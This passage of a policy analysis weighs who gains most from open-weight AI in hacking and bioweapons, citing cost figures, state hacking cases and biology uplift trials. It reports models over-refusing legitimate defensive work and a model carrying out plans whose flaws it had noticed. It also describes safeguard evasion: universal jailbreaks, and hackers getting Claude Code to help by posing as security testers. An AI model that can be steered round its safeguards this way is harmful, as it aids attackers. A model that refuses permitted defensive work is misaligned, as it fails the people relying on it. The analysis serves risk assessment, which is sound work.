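AISI based these estimates on the developers' advertised prices but ran the open models through other providers, so an attacker's actual costs could differ. Commey points out that the figures leave out the operator's labour and the cost of getting access to a target.

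The saving matters most to attackers who make many attempts. Almost anyone could afford a single $85 run, and a state would hardly notice the expense. But at these prices, 1,000 runs would cost $85,000 with the Claude model and $1,190 with DeepSeek's, and that difference could determine whether a small criminal group tries at all.

Repeated attempts can also make up for a weaker model. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would solve 75% of professional-level hacking challenges if it had 367 tries at each. A well-resourced attacker could make that many attempts unseen while searching a private copy of software for flaws. On a live network, so many failed attempts would probably attract attention.

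### Who can run the best open models?

Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators (specialised AI chips) for running Kimi K3. The weights alone would fill the memory of 18 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Commey argues that anyone without the recommended equipment can download the model but is still far from being able to use it. A beginner is unlikely to have that equipment, but a profitable criminal group or a smaller state programme might be able to buy or rent it. Retraining the model would require even more computing power, as well as people who know how to do it.

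These requirements are the best reason to think that open release favours moderately resourced attackers. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that private AI agents could transform a hacking economy of criminals and groups with loose ties to states. Saxe thinks no single task holds most of these attackers back, so they could benefit from help with many parts of their work. They already have the access brokers, payment channels and markets for hacking tools that a beginner lacks.

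But the most dangerous open model need not be the largest. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3, which has 320 billion parameters, leads open models on Epoch's hacking index. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. If GLM-5.3's weights were stored as compactly as Kimi K3's, they would take up about 160 gigabytes, so a handful of chips might be enough to run the model. The larger version of gpt-oss runs on a single 80-gigabyte chip, and the smaller version needs only 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have.

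People can also use open models without owning suitable hardware. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks, a company that hosts open models, was processing over 40 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day by August 2026. A novice could use a large open model through a host like this and pay only for the tokens. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) presents the low price of GLM-5.2, roughly half that of closed rivals, as one sign that the barrier to entry for malicious hackers is falling.

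Even sophisticated attacks may need little computing. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had GLM-5.3 study security fixes for the Firefox browser that its developer had published but not yet delivered to users. The model worked out how to attack versions without the fixes, so that an attacker could read files on a user's computer if the user visited a web page. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) puts the cost at roughly $1,000 for each of six Firefox releases. That is about the limit of the lowest financial tier in Zhang's scheme for describing attackers.

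An attacker would still have to get people to visit the page and then profit from what it stole. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) uses the Firefox case to argue that finding a way in is only one step of an attack. The open model does the part that used to take rare technical skill, but the remaining steps require organisation and criminal contacts, which novices often lack.

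Novices can therefore get a cheap hosted model that refuses few requests, or run a small altered one on their own computer. A moderately resourced attacker can get a strong, private model retrained for the job. The difference may hardly matter for a simple scam, but it matters more for a break-in that lasts months, because a log of requests could expose the attacker and a sudden ban could stop the work.

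### What is left when closed models are misused too?

Closed safeguards often fail, and attackers have misused closed models as well as open ones. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (general-purpose ways around safeguards) for xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Developers can fix these weaknesses, so an attacker may have to keep finding new ones. But an attacker who can switch between closed models needs only one that is both capable and easy to misuse.

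Closed models seem to have become more restrictive about hacking. In the gpt-oss study, the public version of o3 refused only 0.7% of the hacking tasks, so avoiding refusals gave hackers little reason to choose an open model. By 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 was refusing too often for SaferAI to complete its test. OpenAI and Anthropic also require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting security flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. This evidence comes from different tests and companies, but it suggests that openness now adds more for hackers than it did in 2025, even though open models are still less capable than closed ones.

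The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a real example, although the users were defenders. Commey recounts that when the company tried to analyse records of the attack, commercial models refused because the records contained real attack commands. GLM-5.2, running on Hugging Face's own system, completed the analysis. Attackers working with similar material could meet the same refusals and avoid them by running an open-weight model themselves. One incident cannot show how often this happens, and nobody ran a controlled comparison.

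Open release adds most when attackers can't get access to an equivalent closed model. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model capable of hacking, only to selected defenders. Five months later, Fasano and colleagues judged that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 was also strongly capable of building complete attacks without human help. Attackers whom Anthropic would never have approved could by then download a comparable model.

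Lambert doubted that this changed much. More than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, he saw little public evidence of greater harm, and he thought even an open release of Mythos would have sped up existing trends rather than transformed the risk. By the end of October, after a wave of serious software flaws came to light, he largely stood by this view but was nervous about it.

Who gains most from openness therefore depends partly on who can already misuse closed models. Suppose an open model gives 80% as much help as a closed one, and attackers use it only when the closed model refuses. Suppose also, as in the earlier example, that the capability's usefulness is 0.1 to a novice and 0.6 to the middle group. Each group's gain from openness is then 0.8 × usefulness × the share of its requests that the closed model refuses.

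If the closed model refuses 80% of requests from both, the novice gains 0.06 and the middle group 0.38. But if the middle group has learned to get around the safeguards and is refused only 10% of the time, its gain falls to 0.05, slightly less than the novice's. This calculation leaves out privacy and retraining, which would add more for the middle group because it is better able to run and modify a model on its own hardware.

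## Do leading states gain little from open weights?

Premise 2 is that leading states have good substitutes for open weights, so publishing a model's weights adds little to what they can do. A state can instead train a capable model, steal one, or use another model's outputs to train a copy. The United States and China can train their own. Russia and North Korea have formidable hackers but no developer near the frontier, so for them the premise depends mostly on theft, which is hard to observe.

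### Training a model

American companies build the strongest closed models, so an American agency has little need of an open one for raw capability. China is close behind. The security company Recorded Future (2025) estimated that Chinese models trailed American ones by about three to six months on public rankings of general ability. In AISI's hacking tests a year later, the best Chinese open models were four to seven months behind.

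Russia is in a weaker position than China. The security firm Trend Micro describes China's AI industry as self-sustaining despite sanctions, whereas Russia is short of hardware and relies increasingly on Chinese technology. Even so, a Russia-aligned group created LAMEHUG, which Trend Micro's *Annual APT Report 2025* gives as an example of the first malware to use a language model in practice.

The gap between hacking ability and AI development is even wider in North Korea. According to Cisco Talos, a security research group, North Korean hackers stole $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, in the largest theft of its kind. No North Korean company builds anything close to a frontier model.

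North Korea's haul would have paid for training a leading AI model several times over. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, two leading models of the time. But frontier training also takes thousands of advanced chips and engineers who know how to use them, and a country under sanctions struggles to get either. A hacking programme mainly needs trained people and ordinary computers, so a state can be among the best at hacking but only mid-ranked in AI. A state with nuclear weapons can also be mid-ranked in AI, as Russia and North Korea are.

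### Stealing the weights

RAND's report sorts hacking operations into five tiers of "operational capacity". *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the same tiers to study the theft of training methods.

| Tier | People | Time | Budget | Typical operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One, with limited security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
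| 2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, disgruntled employees |
| 4 | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Many leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
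| 5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Several years | Up to $1 billion | The few highest priorities of the most capable states |

The tiers describe operations, so one state can appear in several of them. The top hacking nations can each run more than 100 tier 4 operations a year, but only a handful at tier 5. Most moderately resourced attackers would fall in tiers 2 and 3.

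Whether an attacker in a given tier could steal a model depends on how well the developer guards it. RAND defines five security levels to match the five tiers. A model guarded at level 1 should be safe from amateurs but not from a professional who can spend a few weeks on the theft. At level 3 it should withstand a crime syndicate, though not a standard operation by a leading state agency. Only level 5 is meant to stop a state that has made the theft a top priority.

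States can use some techniques that weaker attackers can't, but not many. RAND consulted 32 experts and scored 38 ways of getting closer to a company's weights, assuming the company had only basic protection. Eight were probably infeasible for the lowest three tiers of attacker but feasible for tier 4 or 5. The experts agreed less about what states can do than about what criminals can do, so the scores for the top tiers are the least certain.

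A state with a weak AI industry gains more from stealing a model's weights than from stealing the method used to train it. To use stolen weights, it needs to work out the model's basic design and find enough hardware to run it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a stolen training method is useful only with the computing power, data and engineers to carry it out. China could exploit either, while Russia or North Korea would get far more from the weights than from the method.

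There is little public evidence of such thefts. RAND counts one case, or arguably two, in which a leading model leaked permanently, citing a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024. It attributes neither leak to a state. There are signs of more deliberate attempts. TJS Security Command Center's *China-Linked Threat Groups Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) summarises a report by the security company CrowdStrike, which attributes over 58% of state-sponsored attacks on the technology sector to China-linked groups. Five of these groups were pursuing AI training data, infrastructure and intellectual property. The summary does not mention anyone obtaining a frontier model's weights.

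That silence is weak evidence that no theft has succeeded. Many of RAND's national security experts said the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A state would also have good reasons to keep a theft quiet. Banerjee notes in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that exposure would harm the state diplomatically and lead developers to tighten their security, so a thief might get only one chance. The developer could also train its model to react to a secret phrase, then use the phrase to recognise a stolen copy put online.

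Banerjee also doubts that a stolen copy of a released model is worth much when open models are only a couple of months behind. The more valuable target is an unreleased model that could speed up a country's own AI research. If this is right, open weights spare a state from having to steal a model for everyday work. A tier 4 operation may occupy 100 people for a year and still fail, while a download takes a few hours. So even a state that is good at stealing models gains something from open release.

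### Copying a model through its outputs

A developer can also train a weaker model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission.

Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying Claude's abilities on an industrial scale (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and said this broke its terms of service and its ban on use from certain regions. Fortune (2026) questioned where such copying ends and standard industry practice begins. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the accusation.

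The US government took up the complaint in September, when the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese firms of industrial-scale distillation, according to Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026). China's foreign ministry rejected the claims. The commerce ministry gave a fuller reply, reported in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry disputed the seriousness of the practice more than its existence, calling distillation a common and neutral technique and noting that some American firms had disclosed distilling Chinese models. It also threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies.

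If the accusations are correct, Chinese developers have a working but imperfect substitute even for closed American models. A distilled model may not match the original, and it can learn only from the answers the original gives. Claude's refusals to help with hacking would therefore limit what a copy could learn about hacking from it.

Distillation is less useful to a state that has no good model to train, but open weights can fill that gap. The state can download a model and train it on the outputs of a better one. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax publish weights, so anything they learned from Claude may reach Russia and North Korea for free. Distillation, China's best route to a substitute, can therefore lead to an open release, which is the best route for states that lack developers of their own.

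### Why state hackers use open models anyway

Chinese government hackers use published weights, although premise 2 implies that they would gain little from them because China has capable laboratories. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, a Bloomberg story from August 2026, describes research by the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5, which obtained scripts and logs showing hackers affiliated with the Chinese government using DeepSeek throughout their operations. One group, Grimfengxi, used it to write code for exploiting software flaws. Another, Teleboyi, used it to collect 1,000 internet addresses and map a company's domains.

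TeamT5 said that state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began handing routine work to AI and using it to develop malware. This is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may explain part of the increase, and the researchers could not always tell which model a group had used. The comparison also covers the effect of AI as a whole, and the effect of open weights may be much smaller. For example, DeepSeek is a Chinese company, so the Chinese government could probably have obtained access for its own hackers even if DeepSeek had kept its weights private.

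Still, having a frontier laboratory in the country evidently does not mean that every government hacking team can use its best model. The hackers preferred DeepSeek because it was cheap and easy to customise and had few safeguards against hacking. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is more capable, but TeamT5 had recorded no incidents involving it and thought that it cost too much for hackers to run.

Some of the people doing the work aren't government employees. The same story describes a Chinese startup of about ten people that developed hacking tools and sold them for $44,500 to $74,000. Its customers included at least four hacking groups. The activity of one overlapped with that of Mustang Panda, which the US Justice Department says the Chinese government backs. A firm of this size is a moderately resourced attacker and would fit RAND's tier 3. When states buy from such firms, open-weight models that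 help the firms also help the states.

Cost matters to a state when it runs attacks in bulk. DeepSeek V4-Pro is weaker than a Claude model, but it is so much cheaper to run that it makes sense to use it for reconnaissance and try it on thousands of targets. A team can also start sooner with an open model, because it can download the model on the day of its release instead of waiting for its government to build a special system or negotiate with a company.

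Open weights also keep a state's requests away from foreign companies. Chinese groups do use American models when they can. According to TeamT5, a group known as Slime22 got Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to help it move through a Taiwanese company's systems by posing as an engineer running a security test. But using these models risks exposure. In 2025 Anthropic announced that Chinese state-backed hackers had used Claude Code against 30 organisations. If they had run an open model on their own machines, Anthropic would have had no requests to inspect.

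That protects them only from the provider. SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026) describes an espionage campaign whose operators used Claude Code and DeepSeek V4-Pro together against targets including the governments of Thailand and Afghanistan. The security firm Hunt.io discovered the campaign after finding 13 servers in Hong Kong that held stolen source code, attack scripts and the operators' logs.

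A widely available model could also make an attack easier to deny, because thousands of other suspects could have used the same model. Lee (2026) argues in *Dark models* that AI is making Chinese cyberattacks harder to detect and punish. Lawfare's *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting* describes a likely China-linked group that used AI to expand its collection of malware, which included seven families of remote-access tools, five of them new to researchers. Investigators often link attacks by shared tools and habits, which becomes harder if a group can keep producing new tools. But a closed model could write varied malware too, so this is mostly an effect of AI in general.

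Finally, a state that had stolen a frontier model might reserve it for work that nothing else could do, as Banerjee's point about having only one chance suggests. Each additional team with access to it would make a leak more likely, and a leak could prevent the state from getting back into the developer's network. An open model is good enough for phishing emails, and the state would not need to keep it secret.

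### Can only leading states use AI to the full?

In its May 2025 report *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expected that in the near term only highly capable states would have the investment, training data and expertise to realise AI's full potential in advanced operations. It expected most other groups to use or adapt commercial and open models. These expectations seem to favour premise 2.

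This supports the idea that leading states have better options than open weights. But it also implies that they can do the most with a good model, which is a reason to expect them to gain more from open weights. How much they gain depends on whether they already have such a model. The NCSC expected AI to improve the discovery of unknown software flaws for skilled groups able either to fine-tune a model or to build their own national system. China can build one, but a state with excellent hackers and no frontier developer would need a model to fine-tune, which open weights provide. The NCSC thought that capable open releases probably made it easier to build similar models and specialised tools.

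Parts of the judgement are also out of date. The NCSC thought fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027, but OpenAI's models have since broken into AISI's hardest simulated network unaided. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) found in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that the AI available in April 2026 had made hacking ability much more widespread than the models of 2025 had. Advanced uses of AI are probably no longer limited to states, although a simulated network is easier to attack than a well-defended real one.

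States may still gain from open weights. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, argues that even governments have rarely achieved large and lasting effects through hacking, partly because they could not assemble enough experts. AI agents could ease that shortage. Suppose a state runs 100 tier 4 operations a year, each taking 100 people. If AI cut the labour for each by a fifth, the same 10,000 people could run 125. A model would not need to outperform the state's best hackers to have this effect, so a cheap open one might be enough.

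### Which states does the premise fit?

Premise 2 fits the United States and China best. Both have developers at or near the frontier, so another open-weight release adds little to either country's maximum capabilities. Their hackers may still save money, time and effort by using an open-weight model, as China's do.

Withholding a single open model would make little difference to Russia and North Korea when rivals offer similar ones, but ending open release altogether would matter more. If Moonshot withheld its next model, Russian hackers could use one from DeepSeek or Z.ai. If every developer withheld its weights, both countries would have to steal a model, get around a closed model's safeguards, or hope that China shared its own.

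In the earlier example using Commey's formula, a state without a frontier developer had a combined rate of 0.5 per year for theft and rival releases, and a gain of 0.61 after one year. If theft accounts for only 0.2 of that rate, the state's gain compared with a world without any open weights rises to 0.82, above the middle group's 0.44. The numbers are invented, but the reason for the result is general. Such a state has as few substitutes as many moderately resourced attackers, and far more of the people, money and access needed to use a model.

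## In biology, do novices or trained people gain more?

Premise 3 is that novices lack the complementary skills to turn a model's help into an attack, and premise 4 is that moderately resourced attackers have many of those skills. Biology is a good field for testing both claims because a biological weapon takes laboratory work as well as knowledge, and researchers have run controlled trials. In those trials, AI helped novices a lot on written tasks but little in the laboratory. Trained people also wrote better plans with AI, but there seems to be no published laboratory trial of trained people.

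### Novices in the laboratory

By early 2025, AI models were outscoring specialists on written biology tests. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, notes that OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But a high score doesn't show that the model could help a beginner do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial run by Active Site, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks' experience of the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half studied or worked in biological fields. Of the 153, 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off. The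 other 76 had only the internet.

For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in a well-equipped laboratory for four hours a day. They had safety training but no other instruction. Together, their tasks served as a proxy for making a virus from its genetic sequence, although the virus they used was harmless.

Four people with AI (5.2%) finished the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group, which had no AI. With so few successes, the trial could not have reliably detected a modest effect. At the internet group's success rate, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

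When planning the trial, the researchers had assumed that many more people would finish, about 19% without AI and 40% with it. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) describes a survey of 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Their forecasts were 12% without AI and 27% with it. Both the researchers and the forecasters overestimated what novices could do unaided and what AI would add.

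AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In the task of growing human cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on that task. Across all the tasks, the researchers tracked 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group completed 21 of them.

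In an analysis added after the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have slightly reduced the success rate or more than doubled it. A tenfold effect is very hard to reconcile with these results.

The researchers also checked whether people with more biology experience gained more from AI, and found no sign that they did. They had enough successes to check this only for the cell-growing task, and everyone in the trial was close to a beginner, so the result is only weak evidence about trained people.

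The trial was easier than a real attack in that participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one continuous project. But it may understate what a determined novice could do, because participants could not study outside the sessions and had only four hours of training in using AI. The models have also improved since the trial.

### Novices on paper

AI made a much bigger difference when novices only had to write a plan for laboratory work. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a study in which non-experts wrote protocols, or step-by-step laboratory instructions, for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those using leading models as for those using only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

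Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so 4.7 times the odds doesn't mean that 4.7 times as many people succeeded. If 20% of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, for example, 54% of the AI group would have done so. AISI marks protocols out of ten, and a score below five means that something essential is missing. AISI has confirmed in a laboratory that selected protocols work, but carrying out a protocol takes much more than writing a feasible one.

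AISI also reports that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they had a model, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. It had not yet published these studies in full when it described them. In Active Site's trial, people who used AI more did no better. Neither pattern is strong evidence about whether using AI more improves results, since keen participants might both ask more questions and work harder.

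*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of computer-based tasks. The team, mainly from the AI company Scale AI and from SecureBio, recruited 57 people. Those working with AI could consult several leading models at once. Across all the tasks, AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%.

The best-known result comes from the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about fixing problems in difficult experiments. Novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while expert virologists scored 22.2%. The novices came from a group of just ten people, with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

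The experts also had no AI, so the result shows that a beginner with AI can match an expert without it. It doesn't show which of them gains more, because an expert using the same models might have scored far higher than 28%.

AI did not help novices on one task, a long virology problem on which they scored 53% with AI and 58% without. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, and they suspect this removed AI's usual advantage in finding the right source. If so, AI may help trained people who already know where to look less than it helps novices.

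### Why did models do better without the novices?

The Economist's *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (2026) reports that the latest models alone score between 55% and 61% on the virology test, about twice the score of novices who used AI. But the novices used older models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) cites a score of 43.8% for the best model when the test first came out in 2025. That is probably a fairer comparison, and it is still much higher than the novices' score.

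The best model alone also outscored novices using AI on other tests, including one in molecular biology, where the model scored 49% and the novices scored 25%. But novices with AI did better than the best model alone on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many subjects, scoring 28% to the model's 21%.

Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better. Most participants tried to verify the models' answers, and about half said they were unsure what to believe when models disagreed. They had several good models but couldn't reliably tell which one was right, so they sometimes rejected a correct answer.

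On most of the tests, someone who copied the best model's answers would have scored higher than the average novice using AI. Novices could therefore gain more from the same models by learning to use them better or by handing over the whole task. For written work, this counts against premise 3, because a novice's lack of judgement does no harm if the task doesn't require the novice to use any.

But copying works only when the model is usually right, and a novice can't easily tell whether it is. In Active Site's trial, the models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials for assembling DNA. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but they requested the correct ones no more often. Someone also still has to do the physical laboratory work.

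### Tacit knowledge and bad advice

The usual explanation for the gap between written tests and laboratory work is tacit knowledge. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, distinguishes several kinds, which AI might affect differently:

- Somatic knowledge is in the body, such as the feel of using a pipette. A chatbot can do little to supply it.
- Weak tacit knowledge consists of small adjustments that people could put into words but rarely write down. A chatbot that answers questions about a particular experiment might supply much of it.
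- Communal knowledge is spread among specialists in different fields. A model trained on all those fields might partly replace a team.

The trial supports some of this. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone than by reading text.

Other results, however, suggest that tacit knowledge may have been less of an obstacle than bad explicit advice. The researchers had expected beginners to find growing cells hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. Yet more than half of the internet group managed it, and AI seemed to help most with this task. Participants struggled more with assembling DNA, which required correct answers about sequences and materials. Those answers can be written down, but the models got them wrong.

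Chan and colleagues cite a later analysis that also describes the tacit-knowledge barrier as overstated and shows that newer models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus. Accurate guidance would remove one of the main problems in Active Site's trial, but nobody has yet shown that novices can follow such guidance successfully.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a professor at George Mason University who recorded oral histories of Cold War bioweapons programmes, told The Economist that people who need a model's help won't know when its advice is bad. A trained biologist might see at once that an instruction makes no sense, while a beginner might spend two weeks following it.

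A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a procedure has ten steps, a model gives the right instruction for each step with probability a, and the user catches and corrects a share c of its errors. If errors are independent, the chance that the user ends up with ten correct instructions is:

(1 − (1 − a)(1 − c))^10

| Share of errors the user catches (illustrative) | Model right 70% of the time | Model right 90% of the time | Model right 99% of the time |
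|---|---|---|---|
| None (novice) | 3% | 35% | 90% |
| Half (some training) | 20% | 60% | 95% |
| Nine in ten (expert) | 74% | 90% | 99% |

When the model improves from 70% to 90%, the person with some training gains most. Their chance rises by 40 percentage points, compared with 32 for the novice and less than 20 for the expert. When the model improves from 90% to 99%, the novice gains most, with a rise of 55 points. The largest gain shifts from the middle of the skill range to novices, as in the earlier logistic example, although here skill affects only the ability to spot mistakes.

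The calculation leaves out poor manual technique, missing equipment and what people learn from failure. Failure could help novices if it shows them which step was wrong, but often it doesn't, which is why troubleshooting is a separate skill.

Laboratory robots could eventually reduce the need for manual skill. Chan and colleagues describe an experiment in which an OpenAI model wrote instructions that correctly directed a robot to assemble DNA. But someone still has to buy or rent the robot and get access to a laboratory, so automation would probably help people with money more than the typical novice at first.

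### What trained people gain

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed tests of trained biologists. Before it gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it asked people with biology PhDs, but no background in biological weapons or defence, to write a complete protocol for producing a difficult virus. They had 16 hours. Graders checked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

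The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for the ten people who used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The Mythos group also did significantly better than six people who had only the internet. But nobody wrote a complete protocol, and the best attempt still contained two critical failures.

Protocols may score much better on average and still be very unlikely to work. If each of the 18 failures were independent and equally likely, an average of 6.6 failures per protocol would leave about a 0.03% chance of avoiding them all. Lowering the average to 4.3 failures would raise that chance to only about 0.7%, and a 50% chance would require an average of about 0.7 failures. Real mistakes are likely to cluster, so these figures are illustrations rather than estimates of what an actual biologist could do.

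The five protocols that Mythos Preview wrote alone averaged 4.0 critical failures, slightly fewer than those PhD biologists wrote with its help. General training in biology seems to have added little to the written protocol, much as the novices added little on the virology test. The samples are too small to rule out a modest benefit.

The Economist reported that AI also helped PhD-level experts work much more quickly. This trial couldn't show that, since everyone had the same 16 hours. The evidence for it comes from more than a dozen specialists whom Anthropic asked to probe the model for dangerous abilities. They said it could compress weeks of reading across several disciplines into a single session. Their median rating was 2 on a scale of 0 to 4, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time. Only two of the biologists rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist.

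These specialists consistently built largely feasible attack plans with the model. However, Anthropic assumed that experts could already find a credible way to cause catastrophic harm, so the model mostly saved them time. The PhD biologists without that background gained more ability but still didn't produce a workable plan. An expert may therefore gain less ability from the model than a less specialised biologist and still be more dangerous.

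Several specialists thought the model helped most where the user knew least. One of them warned that this might be an illusion, because people find it harder to notice errors outside their own field. If so, asking users how much AI helped them will exaggerate the gains of the less skilled.

### Comparing skill levels directly

A fair comparison would give people at several levels of training the same task, with and without AI. OpenAI came close in early 2024, when it tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students who had taken some university biology. Both groups answered questions about creating a biological threat, and graders scored the answers out of ten. Access to GPT-4 raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25, compared with people of the same level who had only the internet.

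This suggests that the experts gained more, but none of the gains in accuracy was statistically significant. Chan and colleagues describe the overall effect as mild at most. GPT-4 is also far weaker than today's models. The study included no complete novices, so it couldn't have shown an inverted U.

A more recent test points the other way. In June 2026, Anthropic reported an exercise with its new model, Claude Mythos 5, in which six two-person teams designed a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Each team paired a PhD biologist with an expert in using AI. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease, including two world-leading experts on the crop disease in question. The other three were general microbiologists.

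Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. The teams had 16 hours to do work that graders estimated would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Anthropic took the generalists' results as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage.

That would be important, because a moderately resourced group can recruit a general biologist more easily than one of the world's few specialists. But with only six teams, generalists would take the top two places by luck one time in five if expertise made no difference, and the result would not be very surprising even if specialists kept a small advantage. Every team used AI, so the exercise can't show how much anyone gained from it. Every team also included an AI expert, which an ordinary attacker might not have.

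Skill was still an advantage in Anthropic's other tests of Mythos 5. In chemistry, the model helped users more if they had more scientific expertise and were better at prompting it, though people without specialist knowledge also benefited. In another exercise, five teams, each with a PhD biologist, an operations expert and an experienced AI user, planned a biological attack. They reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, but the least on acquiring and producing the agent. Every plan had at least one critical gap.

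Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 could probably speed up a well-resourced team of experts and materially increase the team's chance of making a novel weapon, though it could not replace most world-class experts. Anthropic also treated the model as able to help people with only basic technical training make known weapons. It took much the same view of both groups in its September 2026 assessment of a successor, Mythos 5.1. Like the policy behind them, these assessments don't compare how much each group would gain.

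Chan and colleagues come closest to arguing for an inverted U in biology. They suggest people with basic university training may benefit more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Experts from a neighbouring field could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, while experts in the field itself would mainly gain speed and breadth. States would gain less relative to what they can already do.

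This is reasoning and not a trial result, but the paper adds that even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms for a state that has specialist staff, private data and advanced laboratories. It also singles out insiders, such as employees of a legitimate laboratory, who may already have permission to use the materials that other attackers struggle to get. An insider with little money and no organisation may lack only the knowledge that AI provides.

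### Would AI have helped Aum Shinrikyo?

The Japanese doomsday cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, facilities and trained scientists. In 1995 it killed more than a dozen people by releasing the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway. But its efforts to make biological weapons failed, even though its lead biologist, Seiichi Endo, was a virologist with a PhD, according to Sandbrink.

Sandbrink describes two mistakes that AI might have helped Endo avoid. One theory is that Endo didn't properly understand the difference between the bacterium that causes botulism and the toxin it produces. ChatGPT readily explained this difference when Sandbrink tested it in June 2023. Endo also failed to turn a harmless vaccine strain of anthrax into a dangerous one, despite having relevant written instructions. Sandbrink thinks he might have succeeded with an AI assistant that could tailor the instructions and help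 him troubleshoot.

Whether AI would have corrected the first mistake depends on how Endo used it. Someone who doesn't know he has misunderstood something may never ask about it. Sandbrink hoped that models could point out things a user hadn't thought to ask. But when Anthropic tested Mythos 5 three years later, the model tended to build on the user's assumptions instead of challenging them, and sometimes carried out plans whose flaws it had already identified. A model like that might have helped an overconfident scientist expand and polish his mistaken plan without correcting it.

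AI might have been more useful with the anthrax problem, since Endo knew that his attempt had failed and could have asked why. AISI finds that every leading model it tests now beats human experts on troubleshooting questions. Endo also had laboratory training, so he would have been better able than Active Site's novices to try the suggestions. He is probably most comparable to Anthropic's PhD biologists, whose protocols improved but still contained several fatal errors.

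Sandbrink acknowledges that Aum also failed for other reasons, which a chatbot would not necessarily have addressed. In the long run, AI might make secrecy easier. Sandbrink notes that the Soviet and Iraqi bioweapons programmes struggled to coordinate large teams in secret, and that AI able to do more of the science could let a smaller team attempt the same work.

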